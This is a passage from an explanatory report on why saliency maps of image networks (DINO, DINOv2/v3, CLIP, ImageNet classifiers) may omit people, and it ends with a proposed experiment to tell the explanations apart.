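| 8 pixels | 21.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |

The scores are intersection over union (IoU). DINO and the network trained with labels had the same architecture and training pictures, but the network trained with labels scored little better than one with random weights. This fits the reconstructions by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in which label-free networks preserved more of each picture. The loss, the cropping and the use of a teacher also differed, but Caron and colleagues found similar masks with other label-free methods, so DINO's specific training method is probably not the reason. They give no separate score for people.

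The gap is also smaller in the early and middle layers of the network. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured attention in every layer and found that networks trained with labels did much worse than label-free ones in the later layers, but closer to them in the earlier ones. Training with labels may therefore mostly change what the last layers pass on to the summary. If so, a map from the last layer would miss objects that a map from an earlier layer could show.

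Removing the labels from training does not improve every kind of map either. *Contrastive learning of Class-agnostic Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) tested two class-free methods on a ResNet-50 trained with labels and on one trained without them. Wei and colleagues' method, which finds what many pictures of one category have in common, put an accurate box around ImageNet's labelled object in 59.9% of pictures with the first network and 40.5% with the second. The paper's own method, which learns to separate foreground from background by comparing unlabelled pictures, scored almost the same with both networks, at 65.9% and 66.5%.

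DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, also learned without labels but from much larger collections of pictures, and their features are better for many tasks. Yet Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found that both are far worse than DINO at locating objects without further training. They tested a method that groups image patches with similar features and treats one group as the object.

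To find the cause, Lin and colleagues gave the networks white noise, which contains no objects. The features still formed smooth patterns across the picture, along a small number of directions. On photographs, these directions held 53% of the variation between patches in a medium-sized DINOv2 and 65% in a DINOv3 of the same size. The patterns, and not the objects, therefore largely decided which patches counted as similar. The correction is to shrink each of these directions by a factor

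$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{median}(\lambda)}{\lambda_j}}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ for white noise, and the median is taken over the remaining directions. A direction with 16 times the median variance shrinks to a quarter of its size. Without any retraining, this raised the share of VOC 2007 pictures with a correctly located object from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3.

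The features contained the objects, but the method missed them because of how it compared features. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to a part of the training loss that makes the network predict hidden patches. They trained two small networks, one with this part and one without, on the same pictures in the same order and from the same random seed. The network trained with it kept the patterns up to its last layer and was worse at finding objects. Neither network had learned from labels, so a map can miss objects for reasons other than missing classes.

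### Maps for the word "person"

A map for "person" can also come from CLIP, which has no fixed label set. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. A user puts the word into a short phrase and treats the phrase's similarity to the picture as a class score. Grad-CAM can then compute a map from that score as it would for a classifier, with the text vector replacing the class's weights.

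Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, made such maps for VOC 2012 without training CLIP further. With the text "person", the maps had an IoU of 43.6% with the outlines of people. They tended to mark faces and leave out the rest of the body, perhaps because CLIP treats "person" and "clothes" as separate things. With the text "person with clothes, people, human", the IoU rose to 51.6%, still below the 58.6% average for all of VOC's categories.

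An ImageNet classifier should show the opposite pattern, because ImageNet has classes for clothes. So the parts of a person that appear in a map seem to depend on how the training text or labels divide people up, as well as on whether there is a word for people. *Prompting classes* (2023) found more generally that a dataset's own name for a category is often not the best text for CLIP, and that adding synonyms improved the maps.

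The other words matter too. Lin and colleagues compute the map after softmax, so that each text competes with the others on a list that the user supplies. They did this because the maps of VOC-trained classifiers, which score each category separately, often confuse neighbouring objects such as a person and a cow. Suppose the list has two texts with a probability of 0.5 each, and a unit for fabric raises the score of "person" at a rate of 1. The weight of that unit in the "person" map depends on how strongly it raises the other score:

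$$\text{with "clothes" (rate 2): } 0.5\times0.5\times(1-2) = -0.25$$

$$\text{with "grass" (rate 0): } 0.5\times0.5\times(1-0) = 0.25$$

With the same picture and network, the fabric counts against the person if the list includes "clothes", but in favour if it has "grass" instead. *Frozen CLIP* (2024) lists 25 background words for VOC, following Lin and colleagues. Most are words like "sky" and "road", but one is "helmet", which may remove part of a cyclist from the map for "person".

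How the score was computed also had a large effect. Using the same trained CLIP model, Lin and colleagues got an average IoU of 43.8% when they computed the score from the model's summary of the picture, and 58.6% when they computed it from the average of the patches.

Lin and colleagues also used VOC's labels to tell the method which categories each picture contained. Without that information, a bright area in a "person" map is weaker evidence of a person, because Bilgiç and colleagues found misleading maps for absent objects. Using text instead of class labels removes the fixed list of categories, but the maps still depend on what the training captions described and on the words the user chooses. CLIP also differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training pictures, size and loss, so its "person" maps do not show what adding one class to ImageNet would do.

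### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train the same architecture on the same pictures, with and without a label for people, and compare the resulting features and saliency maps. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest is in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), where Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks into photographs of scenes. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 pictures in total. They then trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

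The scene network was 94.0% accurate with the objects and 95.5% accurate after Yang and Kim removed them, so it did not need them to classify scenes. Yang and Kim compared the object's average brightness in saliency maps from the two networks. Of the methods they tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, with the object brighter in maps from the network whose labels named it. Guided Backpropagation often marked the object in maps from both networks.

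In a second experiment, Yang and Kim labeled pictures only by scene and varied how many of the ten scenes had a dog in every picture. When only the bamboo forest had one, removing the dog lowered accuracy on that scene from 97% to 78%. When all ten had one, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's maps closely matched this pattern, with the dog growing fainter as more scenes included it. People in ImageNet are similar, since they appear with many classes and have no general label.

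This is good evidence that labels can change whether an object appears in a Grad-CAM map, even when the pictures stay the same. It does not show whether the scene network still detected the dogs. Both networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they had already learned to recognise dogs. And a dog pasted at a random position is less closely related to its surroundings than a person holding a rugby ball.

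For people, the experiment could use ImageNet-1k itself. Researchers would train VGG16 from random weights with the usual loss for the 1,000 classes, plus a separate yes-or-no output for "person":

$$L = L_{\text{1,000 classes}} + m\,L_{\text{person}}$$

$m$ would be 1 in one version and 0 in the other, so the extra output would be trained only in the first. The two versions would otherwise be identical, including the random seed. A separate output is better than a 1,001st class because it would let a picture of a woman and a husky keep its original label. The face annotations by Yang, Yau and colleagues could supply most of the new labels, and a modern detector could add people who face away from the camera.

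The first measurement would be a linear probe for people on the last convolutional layer of both networks. An untrained network should serve as the baseline, as it did for Hermann and Lampinen. Putting the probe's weights into the CAM formula would also give a "person" map, even for the network trained without that label. The second measurement would be how bright people are in the maps for the original 1,000 classes, using several methods of making the maps. The third would be how much the class scores change after erasing the person and filling the gap with plausible background.

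For the network without the label, the three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Probe for people | Class scores after erasing the person | Maps for the original classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never learned people | Little better than the untrained baseline | Hardly change | Person missing |
| The class scores do not use people | Almost as good as with the label | Hardly change | Person missing |
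| The procedure loses people | Almost as good as with the label | Change clearly | Person missing with some procedures and visible with others |

The answer could differ between classes. A person may matter to the score for "rugby ball" but not to the score for "husky", so researchers would need to group the results by how often people appear with each class.
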